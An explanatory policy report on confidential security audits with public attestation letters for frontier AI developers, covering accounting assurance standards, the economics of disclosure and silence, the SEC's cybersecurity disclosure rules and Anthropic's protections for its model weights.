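# Confidential Security Audits with Public Attestation Letters for Frontier AI Developers

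## How a confidential audit with a public letter works

A confidential security audit with a public attestation letter lets outsiders rely on a company's security without seeing how it works. An outside person or firm, the assessor, inspects the company's protections under a duty of secrecy and writes a detailed report for a few readers. The assessor also signs a short opinion, the attestation letter, which anyone may read. Accountants have worked in much this way since the 1930s. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level.

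Those companies most need to guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without the developer's monitoring and safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced states.

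In May 2025 Anthropic released a model, Claude Opus 4, under stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The ASL-3 security standard, reprinted in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers include organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams, but not states that single out the company, nor insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

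A hospital, an insurer or a legislator trying to check the claim about criminals would have few details to work with. Anthropic reports more than 100 new controls, which are measures meant to prevent or detect security failures, but it describes only a few. A second person must approve each request for access to the weights, and a limit on outgoing data is meant to make so large a file slow to steal. Most of the other controls appear only in outline. Outside auditors reviewed the early design and made "important suggestions", but Anthropic doesn't name the auditors or disclose the suggestions. Its list of unfinished work includes "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", but it doesn't say how many there are.

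Anthropic (2026) explains in an October 2024 note, still on its policy page, that it kept its security plans general to avoid helping attackers. The plans included decoy systems holding fake weights, which are of little use once a thief knows where they are. Unfortunately, a company with poor security would also have good reason to be this vague.

Even an honest developer can be wrong about its own defences. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes how an outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to a flaw that a few contractors had used to reach models outside their assigned work. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic disclosed the episode itself, but the flaw had been open for several weeks and Anthropic had not found it without the tip.

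Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already commits the company to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections and to commission a third-party review roughly once a year. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it would not answer the hospital's question. Brundage and colleagues doubt that publishing more would answer it either, because many of the details are rightly secret and most readers could not interpret them. They also see a commercial problem, because buyers cannot tell careful developers, who pay for real security, from careless ones, who spend less and make similar claims.

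### The parties and the steps

The vocabulary of these audits comes from accountancy. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for examining things other than accounts, allows competent assessors who are not accountants, provided they meet equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. It distinguishes a "responsible party" (here the developer), a "practitioner" (the assessor) and "intended users" (the people the practitioner expects to rely on the result). Someone must also engage the assessor, and in practice the developer usually does.

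The parties want different things. The developer wants to win cautious customers, to have evidence to show an insurer or a court, and perhaps to find its weak points before a thief does. It also wants a cheap process and a favourable letter. The assessor wants to be paid and rehired next year, but does not want to have signed a letter shortly before a theft. Directors and regulators need to know what is broken. The public wants a plain answer from an assessor who is free to give an unfavourable one, which is difficult when the developer pays the assessor.

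**Criteria.** The audit starts with written criteria against which the assessor will judge the developer. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies. Its *AT Section 101* requires criteria to be unbiased, measurable, relevant, and complete enough to omit nothing that would change the conclusion. An assessor should refuse the job if the criteria are so vague that competent people would not ordinarily reach similar measurements.

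The claim "Highly protected against most attackers" would probably fail that test on its own, while "No one can read the weights without a second person's approval" would probably pass. Choosing a weaker form of assurance does not avoid the test, because the PCAOB applies it to both forms.

The developer or whoever hires the assessor normally selects the criteria, and the choice can decide the result. According to Anthropic, on 14 May 2025 it amended a footnote to its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic announced that month that it was implementing the standard. It called the revision minor and published it, and a company may reasonably decide which threats to tackle first. But if a letter had said only "met the ASL-3 standard",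 without naming the version, most readers would not have known about the change.

The criteria must also be available to whoever reads the opinion. If only certain parties can see them, the PCAOB requires the assessor to restrict the report to those parties. A public letter therefore needs public criteria. A developer can publish criteria while keeping implementation details confidential, for example by publishing the requirement for two approvals but not the software that enforces it.

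**Management's assertion.** The developer then signs its own claim that its security meets the criteria. It needs its own grounds for the claim and may not rely solely on the assessor's tests. If a developer that has hired the assessor declines to sign, the assessor must treat this as a limit on the examination. The signature keeps responsibility for security with the people who run it, and it means that someone inside the company has made the claim if it turns out to be false.

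**Engagement.** The developer and assessor agree in advance on the level of assurance and on which systems, sites, period and threats the assessment covers. The assessor must be independent and must understand the subject, bringing in specialists if necessary. Assessing the security of model weights requires security engineers, whatever type of firm conducts the audit.

**Evidence.** The PCAOB ranks evidence that an assessor observes or tests directly above what staff report, and evidence from independent outside sources above the company's own. In the two-approval example, an assessor might interview the head of security, read the access logs, or use an ordinary employee's machine to try to fetch the weights without the required approvals. The interview costs the least and provides the weakest evidence. An exception is a tested instance in which a control did not work as described. The assessor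 has to judge whether the exceptions, individually or together, are material, which roughly means serious enough to influence a reasonable reader.

The developer must also confirm in writing that it has given the assessor all the relevant information it knows of. If the assessor doubts that statement, they must reconsider the rest of the evidence too.

The audit produces two documents, a confidential full report and a public letter. The full report describes the controls, the tests and the failures. Brundage and colleagues would send it to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, and give everyone else a summary or redacted version. PCAOB rules support keeping the documents separate. If an assessor combines restricted and unrestricted material in one report, the whole report is restricted, but a separate general report stays open to everyone. Software and cloud companies already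 pair a confidential SOC 2 report with a public SOC 3 summary.

The IAASB requires an opinion to include, among other things, the level of assurance, the criteria, each side's responsibilities, any significant limits on what an assessment could establish, a summary of the work, the conclusion, a signature and a date. An opinion about management's assertion must quote the assertion, accompany it or tell readers where to find it. The assessor's own file supports both documents and must let an experienced colleague with no connection to the job understand how the assessor reached the conclusion.

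### Four opinions and two strengths of assurance

The conclusion takes one of four forms. The sentences below are invented, but they follow the pattern of the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, which covers the clean form, and *AS 3105*, which covers the other three.

| Opinion | When the assessor gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (formally "unqualified" or "unmodified") | The evidence is sufficient and shows no material failure | "In our opinion, the controls over model weights met the criteria, in all material respects, from January to June." |
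| Qualified | One matter is material but does not undermine the whole | "In our opinion, except for emergency accounts that one engineer could use alone, the controls met the criteria in all material respects." |
| Adverse | Failures are both material and widespread | "In our opinion, the controls did not meet the criteria." |
| Disclaimer | The assessor could not get enough evidence to judge | "The developer did not let us test its cloud provider's systems, and we express no opinion." |

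The PCAOB requires the word "except" or "exception" in a qualified opinion and forbids "subject to", which it considers too weak. If a client significantly restricts the work, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. Applied to security, that rule would stop a developer from denying the auditor access to its worst system and still getting a clean letter for the others. The scope deserves as much attention as the opinion, however, because the two sides could avoid the rule by leaving that system out of the scope from the start.

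Outsiders with private access to an AI developer's material can publish unfavourable conclusions, though the clearest example is not about security. Anthropic gave METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, non-public material supporting Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR concluded in its published *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. This was expert commentary, not a formal opinion of the kind in the table, but an adverse letter would serve much the same purpose.

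Opinions also differ in strength. Under reasonable assurance, the assessor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the result positively: "In our opinion, the controls met the criteria." Limited assurance leaves a larger risk, and the assessor says only that "nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that the controls failed to meet the criteria." The PCAOB calls the first kind of work an examination and the second a review.

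In a review, the assessor generally asks questions and compares internal information, without the inspection and testing that an examination would add. For model weights, this could mean talking to the security team and looking at its statistics without testing whether the protections work. A hurried reader could easily mistake "nothing came to our attention" for good news. The IAASB anticipates this and requires the assessor to state that limited assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance.

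Even reasonable assurance does not provide certainty. Brundage and colleagues proposed a different, four-level scale for AI, based on how much the assessor takes on trust. An assessor at the lowest level relies heavily on what the company provides, while one at the highest level could rule out material deception by the company. They placed the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level and judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

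### Where the model comes from, and where it fits badly

Two laws passed after the crash of 1929 established the public audit opinion in American business. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies offering securities to the public to file financial statements certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and let it require certified accounts every year from publicly traded companies. Investors received the accounts and the accountant's opinion, while the accountant kept the working papers (the samples, calculations and queries behind the opinion).

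After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB and required management to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting. At larger listed companies, the auditor must now give an opinion on those controls as well as on the financial statements. The Act also put auditing standards under public supervision. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Report* (2017), for example, covers new rules on the wording of opinions that the PCAOB had to submit to the SEC, including a duty to describe the matters that most challenged the auditor.

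Under the accounting model, a listed company must disclose even an adverse audit opinion. A developer that voluntarily commissions an attestation letter might withhold an adverse one unless its contract or the law prevents it. RAND, drawing on security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, treats verification and enforcement as separate requirements, and an attestation letter provides only verification.

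A more fundamental difference from a financial audit is that accounts are public, so readers can examine what the auditor vouches for. Analysts can compare the figures with last year's or a competitor's and ask why profits are rising while cash runs out. A security letter gives readers only a sentence or two of assertion and nothing to compare it with. The Sarbanes-Oxley opinion on controls is a closer precedent, since shareholders do not see those controls in detail either. But they do see the accounts that the controls produce, and a bad failure tends to show up eventually as corrected figures. The theft of model weights may never be discovered, because copying them leaves the originals in place.

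Security audits also face a different adversary from financial audits. The PCAOB's model opinion covers misstatement "whether due to error or fraud", but a dishonest finance director is trying to fool the auditor about a year that is already over. A thief studies the current defences and may attack the day after the assessor signs. Under the IAASB's rules, the assessor has no duty to carry out further tests after the date of the opinion, and Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions about AI systems can become misleading within days or weeks. Materiality also applies less well to security. A small error in a large company's financial statements usually stays small, while one forgotten account with access to the weights could be enough for a thief to steal all of them.

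The qualified opinion causes the most practical trouble. A financial auditor who objects to how a company accounted for some leases must explain the objection, which does little harm beyond perhaps lowering the share price. But a security assessor who writes "except for emergency accounts that one engineer could use alone" reveals a weakness to every reader, including attackers. The developer could fix the flaw before the letter is published, if there is time, or the assessor could describe it so vaguely that the warning is of little use to readers.

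## Which security details help attackers and what silence tells outsiders

A developer has an obvious reason to hide from thieves an emergency account that one engineer can use alone. Other details are harder to judge. A developer has good reason to hide what sets off its alarms and almost none to hide that it has alarms, yet it could cite "security reasons" for both. Economists have a fairly precise account of what outsiders should conclude when they get no details at all.

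### Which secrets are worth keeping

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "the system" he meant the code books, tables and machines. Only the key, a short setting that the sender and recipient share and can change, had to stay secret. He reasoned that an army that gave secret equipment to many of its officers would risk losing it in every engagement.

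Kerckhoffs also thought that officials trusted their ciphers too much. He reports that during the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered message reached the French war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister asked his son, an officer, to try it without the key, and the son read it within a few hours.

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, designers should build a system as if the enemy already had the plans, but they don't have to publish them. The common short form, "no security through obscurity", makes it sound as if they do. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, extends the idea from ciphers to any security system. Every secret is a possible point of failure, so designers should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily. Keys can be kept few and are easy to replace. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post on a Princeton University blog, points out that a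 company can use different keys in different places to limit the damage from losing one, and can calculate how much effort it would take to guess a random key. Nobody can calculate how much effort it would take to discover a secret design.

Model weights are a poor secret because they are hard to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, observe that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget his third requirement, which includes being able to change the key at will. A developer can replace a stolen password in minutes, but to replace stolen weights it would have to train another model, and the thief would still have the old one. A developer that wants to keep its weights private therefore has one large secret it cannot replace, and should rely as little as possible on others like it.

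Soldiers hide much more than cryptographers do, with good reason. As CITP notes, an army can't encrypt a troopship, so it must hide the route. In 2004 the law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each side is right. In his model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, the answer depends on how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Publishing the design of widely used encryption software helps defenders a lot, because outside experts find mistakes and every user benefits from the repair, while attackers learn little they couldn't have found out anyway. Publishing the position of a military base's booby traps helps only attackers. A warning about a flaw that many companies share helps both sides, so the sender would ideally pass it only to trusted defenders. Publishing facts that anyone can already look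 up helps neither side much.

The answer also depends on whether attackers can keep trying. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of the argument, contrasts a pit covered with leaves with a hidden camera. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but his friends will walk around it. The camera can record one trespasser after another without any of them learning where it is. Secrecy lasts longer when attackers get few attempts, learn little from each one and cannot tell others what they learned.

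Secrecy protects some of a frontier developer's defences better than others. Anyone can probe its public login pages thousands of times with little effort or risk, so hiding how they work won't help for long. Secrecy about the inner defences can slow down intruders who are inside, because they risk detection with every step. It helps less against former employees, who already know much of the design.

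Publishing security details would also do less to protect a developer than it does to protect popular software. A software company may have to tell millions of customers to install a fix, whereas a developer guarding its own weights can fix its systems without telling the public. If it kept the details secret, the developer would lose the free advice of outside experts. A confidential audit replaces only some of that advice, since one firm will miss things that a large community might have found.

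Neither Kerckhoffs nor Swire ranked the details of a company's security, but their reasoning suggests the following order. The examples are invented.

| Kind of detail | Example | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| That a control exists | Access to the weights requires two approvals | Low |
| How it is designed | Which job roles can approve, and which software enforces the rule | Low to moderate |
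| How it is configured | The current settings and the names of the approvers | Moderate to high |
| When alarms trigger | How much data can leave before staff receive an alert | High |
| Which flaws are still open | An emergency account that skips the second approval | Highest, until someone fixes it |

Attackers already expect a serious company to have the basic controls, and knowing about them may deter some attackers. Swire gives the example of a high wall, which an army can see from far away before deciding whether to attack. Yet outsiders often cannot learn even this much about frontier developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found it unclear whether leading developers used several recommended protections for model weights, including access controls and insider threat detection. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues thought the industry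 could be more open with little or no harm to security. However, a complete list of controls also reveals which ones are missing, and decoys are better left off it.

The security design deserves some protection because having it saves an attacker time, but a developer should assume that it will eventually leak. Configuration details are specific to one company and valuable to an intruder, though the company can change many of them after a leak. Alarm settings can stay secret through many attempted intrusions if the developer doesn't publish them, because a failed attempt may teach the attacker nothing about how he was detected.

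Unfixed flaws are the most sensitive details because attackers can use them to break in. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, and it increased the risk of a first attack after someone had reported the flaw. A flaw in one developer's own systems has only one possible target, but publishing it would still save attackers the work of finding it.

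Security details can quickly stop being sensitive. Once engineers have closed a flaw and checked for others like it, an account of what went wrong is of little use to attackers and may help other companies. Bommasani and colleagues recommend warning those who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. The SEC lets listed companies leave certain sensitive technical details out of their incident reports.

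### What outsiders should make of silence

Suppose a developer publishes none of this. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who discloses nothing. Kevin Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains the argument with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer should guess that the rest average 2.9. A student with a 3.5 therefore does better by revealing it. Once everyone above 2.9 has done so, the guess for the rest falls to 2.45, and more students reveal theirs. This continues until only the students with the lowest average stay silent.

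In practice, companies keep many secrets, and not all of these companies are bad. In *Essays on Disclosure*, a review of this research, Verrecchia (2001) returns to his 1983 explanation that disclosure is costly. A company with moderately good news may stay silent because disclosure would cost more than the company would gain. Buyers still mark silent companies down, but they should no longer assume the worst, because some decent companies stay silent to avoid that cost.

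A simple version shows how much the cost matters. Let q be the quality of a developer's security, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that customers value each developer at the quality they expect. A developer that proves its quality receives q but pays a cost c, which leaves q − c. Silent developers all receive the same value, because customers can't tell them apart. If every developer below some threshold t stays silent, their average quality is t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

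t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

Suppose the cost of disclosure, c, is 0.2, mostly because published details would help attackers. Developers with a quality below 0.4 stay silent, and customers value them at 0.2. A developer with a quality of 0.35 is worth more than that, but proving it would leave the developer with only 0.15. (At a cost of 0.5 or more, no developer would disclose.) If an attestation letter reveals so little to attackers that the cost falls to 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.1, and customers value the remaining silent developers at 0.05. The developer at 0.35 then gets a letter and ends up with 0.30.

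Any developer below 0.25 is worse off than before, because outsiders used to be unable to tell it from better ones and valued it at 0.2. Developers with weak security therefore have a reason other than protecting their systems to oppose attestation letters.

The lower cost still reduces average spending across all developers, from 0.12 (60% pay 0.2 each) to 0.045 (90% pay 0.05 each). Smith notes that even this spending is a waste for the companies, since on average disclosure doesn't raise their value. It may be worthwhile for customers, though, because the model leaves out the benefit of choosing a safer supplier and the effort that developers might put into security once buyers could see the difference.

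A letter may not cost a developer less overall than publishing a description of its controls. The developer must pay for the assessor and its engineers' time, whereas posting a description online costs almost nothing. The letter lowers the total cost only if giving attackers less help reduces the developer's losses by more than the audit adds in expenses. The figures of 0.2 and 0.05 are illustrative.

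The result also depends on the letter being truthful. Smith states this assumption and suggests that an auditor or the threat of a lawsuit might ensure truthfulness. Verrecchia reports that other researchers have questioned the assumption. He writes that audited accounts may back up what a manager discloses, but that the honesty of forward-looking information is harder to assess. That difficulty applies here, because a customer who wants to know whether the weights are safe is partly asking for a forecast.

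If assessors instead sign for anyone who pays 0.05, every developer buys a letter, because customers would suspect a developer without one. The letters then don't help customers tell strong developers from weak ones, so customers value every developer at the average of 0.5, and each developer is 0.05 poorer. Assessors who make only occasional mistakes do less damage; how much less depends on how often they pass weak developers.

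Companies may also stay silent because they don't know how good they are. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this lets companies with bad news stay silent too, since buyers cannot tell them from companies with nothing to report. Suppose disclosure is free but half of all developers have never measured their security. The silent group then contains those developers, whose quality averages 0.5, and the informed developers below the threshold t, whose quality averages t/2. Customers value the group at its average quality, which equals t when t is about 0.41, so informed developers below 0.41 stay silent even though disclosure is free.

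Anthropic's failure to notice its contractor-access flaw suggests that this kind of ignorance is realistic. A developer can't claim ignorance after an audit if outsiders know the audit took place. A law could therefore help just by requiring developers to commission audits and announce that they had done so, even if they could withhold the results.

Real buyers may not infer anything from a missing letter. A hospital comparing AI products, for example, may never think about the security of model weights. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, customers also have few chances to learn what silence usually means. Smith cites evidence that company managers, too, depart from the theory by publishing bad forecasts more often than it can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they stay quiet.

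### When secrecy protects the company

A company may keep a security detail secret because it would help attackers or because it would help rivals. Swire separates these two motives in a 2006 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. The company may also want to avoid embarrassment, for example if its engineers have ignored a rule for months. Outsiders cannot tell from the silence which of these reasons applies.

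Swire argued in 2001 that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more than is good for society, and that government agencies have strong incentives to do the same because they face no market pressure. A sceptic could reasonably object that confidential audits make this worse by giving a company a respectable reason to publish only a page or two.

But the assessor, unlike the public, has seen the hidden material and can test the company's reason for hiding it. The assessor can ask whether attackers could easily find the detail anyway, whether it describes a current weakness or one that engineers have already fixed, and whether the company could change it after a leak. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a company loses little or no competitive advantage by publishing what its rivals already know.

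Anthropic, for example, does not publish the number of exceptions and bypasses to its security controls. A list of their locations would help an intruder much more than the total would, although a large total might encourage an attack. The total would also give customers some idea of how consistently the company applies its own controls. An assessor might well decide that the company should publish the total but keep the list secret.

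However, the assessor has reasons to side with the company. The company pays the assessor, and few people will ever find out if the assessor lets it hide too much. If the assessor insists on publishing a detail that a thief later uses, it will share the blame with the company. One partial remedy is to make the assessor state publicly whether the missing material matters to its conclusions, so that helping to hide an embarrassment would mean signing a false statement.

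## What the SEC's cybersecurity rules make public and let companies withhold

A regulator can decide what companies should publish by writing one rule for all of them, without sending an assessor to any. The SEC did this for cybersecurity in July 2023. Its draft rules would have required listed companies to disclose much more than the final rules do, and many companies objected that the disclosures would help attackers. The SEC (2023) responded at length when it published the final rules, so outsiders can see which details it dropped and which it kept.

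The first rule, Item 106 of Regulation S-K, covers annual reports. (Regulation S-K is the SEC's main list of what companies must disclose besides their accounts.) A company must describe its processes, "if any", for assessing and managing material cybersecurity risks, in enough detail for a reasonable investor to understand them. It must also explain how its board oversees those risks, which managers handle them and what expertise those managers have.

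The second, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, covers incidents. Once a company decides that an incident is material, it has four business days to report the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, along with the likely effect on the business. An incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. Because the four days run from the company's decision rather than the discovery of the incident, the company has a reason to decide slowly. The SEC therefore requires a decision "without unreasonable delay" and gives examples of unreasonable delay, such as putting off a board committee's meeting or changing the company's procedures to allow more time.

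The SEC thought its earlier guidance had not worked. Its staff found that companies gave very different amounts of detail about incidents, and that most companies that reported an incident did not describe how they oversaw cybersecurity risk. The SEC also cited evidence that late reporting leaves shares mispriced, which lets attackers and employees profit by trading before the news comes out.

### What the SEC took out

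The draft of March 2022 drew more than 150 comment letters. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Draft (2022) | Final rules (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen data | Say whether anyone stole, altered or used data | Say so only if it is a material part of the incident |
| Repairs | Say whether the incident is continuing and whether the company has fixed it | No duty |
| Prevention and detection | Discuss what the company does | No duty |
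| Recovery plans | Discuss any plans | No duty |
| Past incidents | Say whether they led to changes in policies or technology | No duty |
| Outside assessors | Say whether the company uses them | The same, without names or results |
| Board | Say how often it discusses cybersecurity and which directors have expertise | Say who oversees the risk and how they learn about it |

Some of these cuts are easy to defend. A company that reports an unfinished repair tells attackers about an open flaw. But an attacker gains little from learning that a large company has a recovery plan, and a customer might well want to know if it has none. The SEC also replaced "policies and procedures" with "processes", partly to keep out operational details that attackers could use.

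A further instruction lets a company leave technical information about its systems, weaknesses and planned response out of an incident report if that detail would interfere with the response or repair. It doesn't let the company hide the incident itself. Several commenters wanted companies to be able to do so, arguing that an announcement would warn intruders that they had been found. The SEC accepted that some risk remained but thought investors' need for the information justified it.

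Suppose a listed developer discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that someone has copied its model weights, and decides on Wednesday 10 March that the theft is material. It must file with the SEC by Tuesday 16 March. The company would have to disclose the theft and what it expects the theft to cost, but it could leave out how the thief got the weights if describing that would hinder the repair.

Only the US Attorney General could delay the filing on security grounds, by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a risk to national security can justify up to another 60 days. Together, these delays could take the developer to 14 July, after which the SEC could allow more time.

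The developer could not avoid disclosing a theft by saying that the weights were on a cloud provider's machines or that nobody had used them yet. The SEC gives the example of a company that can foresee harm from stolen intellectual property before any occurs. However, disclosure depends on whether the theft matters to shareholders. If a thief took one model from a company that earns most of its money from advertising, the loss might be small for shareholders but serious for everyone else. The company would also file nothing about a theft it never discovered.

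Several commenters wanted companies without cybersecurity policies to say so explicitly. The SEC replied that investors could infer it, because such a company would report a material risk and then describe no process for dealing with it. This is the same argument from silence, but it is stronger here than for voluntary disclosure because a company can't use the cost of disclosure to explain leaving out an answer the law requires, though it can still answer vaguely.

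Two commenters wanted the SEC to require companies to disclose whether a third party had audited their cybersecurity programmes, which is close to asking for an attestation letter. The SEC declined to require this or numerical measures of risk, though companies may disclose either voluntarily. It also decided not to make companies name their outside assessors or describe the services they provide, for fear of adding to the companies' vulnerabilities. A company can therefore truthfully write "we engage third-party assessors" whether it hired a consultant for an afternoon or passed a six-month examination.

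### What the filings tell investors

Five trade groups for banks and securities firms, including the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), have asked the SEC to withdraw both rules. In May 2025, they asked it to withdraw the incident rule (SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking*, 2025). In April 2026, they repeated that request and asked it to withdraw Item 106 as well (SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026).

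The trade groups say that companies' Item 106 descriptions have come to feature similar frameworks, reporting lines and committees. They suggest that companies copy one another and even adopt processes to fit the rule. This is plausible, because borrowing a competitor's wording is less risky for a lawyer than writing something specific that may turn out to be false. But the groups want the rule eliminated, and they do not say how many filings they compared or how much of the wording was the same.

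The groups also argue that these same descriptions give attackers a "roadmap". The two complaints partly conflict, because an attacker learns little about one company from text that would fit any of its competitors. The groups' most concrete example is that companies disclose which officers run particular security processes, which could help a fraudster impersonate them. But many companies already publish their officers' names and titles, so the filing may give a fraudster little extra help.

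In May 2024, a senior SEC official reminded companies that Item 1.05 was for material incidents only and asked them to stop using it for minor ones. SIFMA and the other groups report that companies have since made about 50 cyber-related filings under Item 8.01, an older heading for other news, and that filings under Item 1.05 fell by more than half in 2025. The groups conclude that Item 1.05 is unnecessary, but filings under it would also be expected to fall if companies followed the official's request. If the SEC withdrew Item 1.05, companies would also no longer have to meet its four-day deadline, because Item 8.01 doesn't have one.

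The groups are more convincing about timing. Four days after deciding that an incident is material, a company may still be trying to remove the intruder, yet it has to publish an account that may be wrong. The groups also say that criminals have threatened to report victims to the SEC unless the victims pay a ransom. Banks already report incidents confidentially under at least ten federal requirements, and the groups think the details belong in those reports. Regulators would then get something like a full audit report, but the public would get no equivalent of the attestation letter.

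The SEC may yet agree with the groups. In January 2026 its chair, Atkins, announced a review of all of Regulation S-K and invited suggestions (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reports that the groups were still pressing their case that June, while asking Congress to keep a law that protects the confidential sharing of information about threats. The large set of changes that the SEC proposed in November was to its executive pay rules, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). Repealing the cybersecurity rules would ordinarily require a separate proposal, a comment period and a vote.

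### Who would catch a false description

No assessor tests an Item 106 description before a company publishes it. The company's financial auditor reads the rest of the annual report for conflicts with the financial statements but has no duty to verify the security description. SEC staff review filings and sometimes ask companies about them, but they don't inspect the companies' systems. The main check on accuracy is the fear of a lawsuit from shareholders or the SEC.

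The SEC's best-known attempt to use that threat went badly. In October 2023 it sued SolarWinds, a software company, and its head of security. Russian intelligence officers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds' software updates and used it to break into some customers' systems. The SEC alleged that the company had told the public its security was good while its staff knew of serious failings. The events predated the 2023 rules, so the SEC relied on older laws against fraud and on the duty to keep proper accounting controls.

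In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of *SEC v. SolarWinds*, including the claims about the company's risk warnings and its first reports of the attack. He also rejected the SEC's argument that "internal accounting controls" included cybersecurity controls in general. He let one important claim proceed, finding that the SEC had a plausible case that a security statement on SolarWinds' website, which described strong passwords and careful limits on access, was fraudulent. No court decided whether it was, because the SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and gave up the right to bring it again.

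The SEC had more success against four companies that had suffered intrusions connected with SolarWinds. In October 2024 the companies agreed to pay a total of about $7 million to settle charges that they had played down the intrusions. Unisys, one of the four, had described its cybersecurity risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. Two SEC commissioners objected to the charges, and SIFMA quotes their view that the agency should treat hacked companies as victims of a crime, not perpetrators.

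The threat of SEC enforcement has probably weakened since then. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that SEC actions against public companies fell by 71% in the 2026 fiscal year, though that figure covers every kind of violation. Shareholders can still sue, but they would have trouble proving that a company's description was false without access to its internal documents, and they would usually start looking only after a breach.

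### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic came under these rules when it listed its shares in November 2026. It had filed its prospectus on 26 October as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The risk section is 93 pages long (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). In it, Anthropic warns that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

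Such a section is a poor guide to a company's security, however long it is. A company can meet its duty by warning that someone might steal its model weights, without saying how difficult that would be. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee wanted prospectuses to include the Item 106 description because companies about to list may face greater cybersecurity risks, but the SEC refused in order to limit the burden on companies. Anthropic's first public shareholders therefore had no right to such a description when they bought their shares.

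The banks that sell a company's shares when it goes public have reason to check its claims, because they can be liable for false statements in the prospectus unless they made a reasonable investigation. But their job is to help the company sell its shares, and they do not publish what they find.

Anthropic's first annual report should be due by the end of March 2027, if its financial year ends in December. Under the present rules, Anthropic will have to include an Item 106 description, saying whether it uses outside assessors and has processes for identifying risks from its suppliers. It won't have to name the assessors or disclose what they examined or concluded. Item 106 doesn't mention model weights, the two approvals for access to them, or the number of exceptions to Anthropic's controls.

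Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 protections already gives the public more technical detail than this. The annual report may add something about the board and managers. It will also carry more legal risk, since shareholders can sue over misleading statements in it. The surviving claim against SolarWinds suggests that a listed company should be just as careful about what it says on its website.

As a public company, Anthropic now has a deadline for disclosing security incidents that shareholders would care about, which it didn't have when it was private. If it discovered a theft of its most valuable weights, it would struggle to argue that shareholders would not care. The contractor-access flaw of April 2026 probably would not have required a filing.

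In later years, Anthropic will also need the Sarbanes-Oxley opinion on its financial controls. Those controls might cover who can change the sales records, but would not ordinarily cover who can copy a model. An investor who reads a clean opinion on "internal control" could easily assume it covers both.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were filing these reports before Anthropic listed. Each also develops AI models, but Item 106 applies to the whole company, and a description that covers advertising, shops or office software may include nothing specific about how model weights are protected. The same would apply to xAI, which belongs to SpaceX according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A private developer with no other duty to report to the SEC need not file either document, however capable its models are.

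## What the assessor examines and how its file is kept secret

Unlike the SEC, an assessor inspects the company's systems, and may spend months at a frontier developer before signing a letter. By then the assessor's file describes how the developer guards its model weights and where the defences fail, so anyone trying to steal the weights would want the file too.

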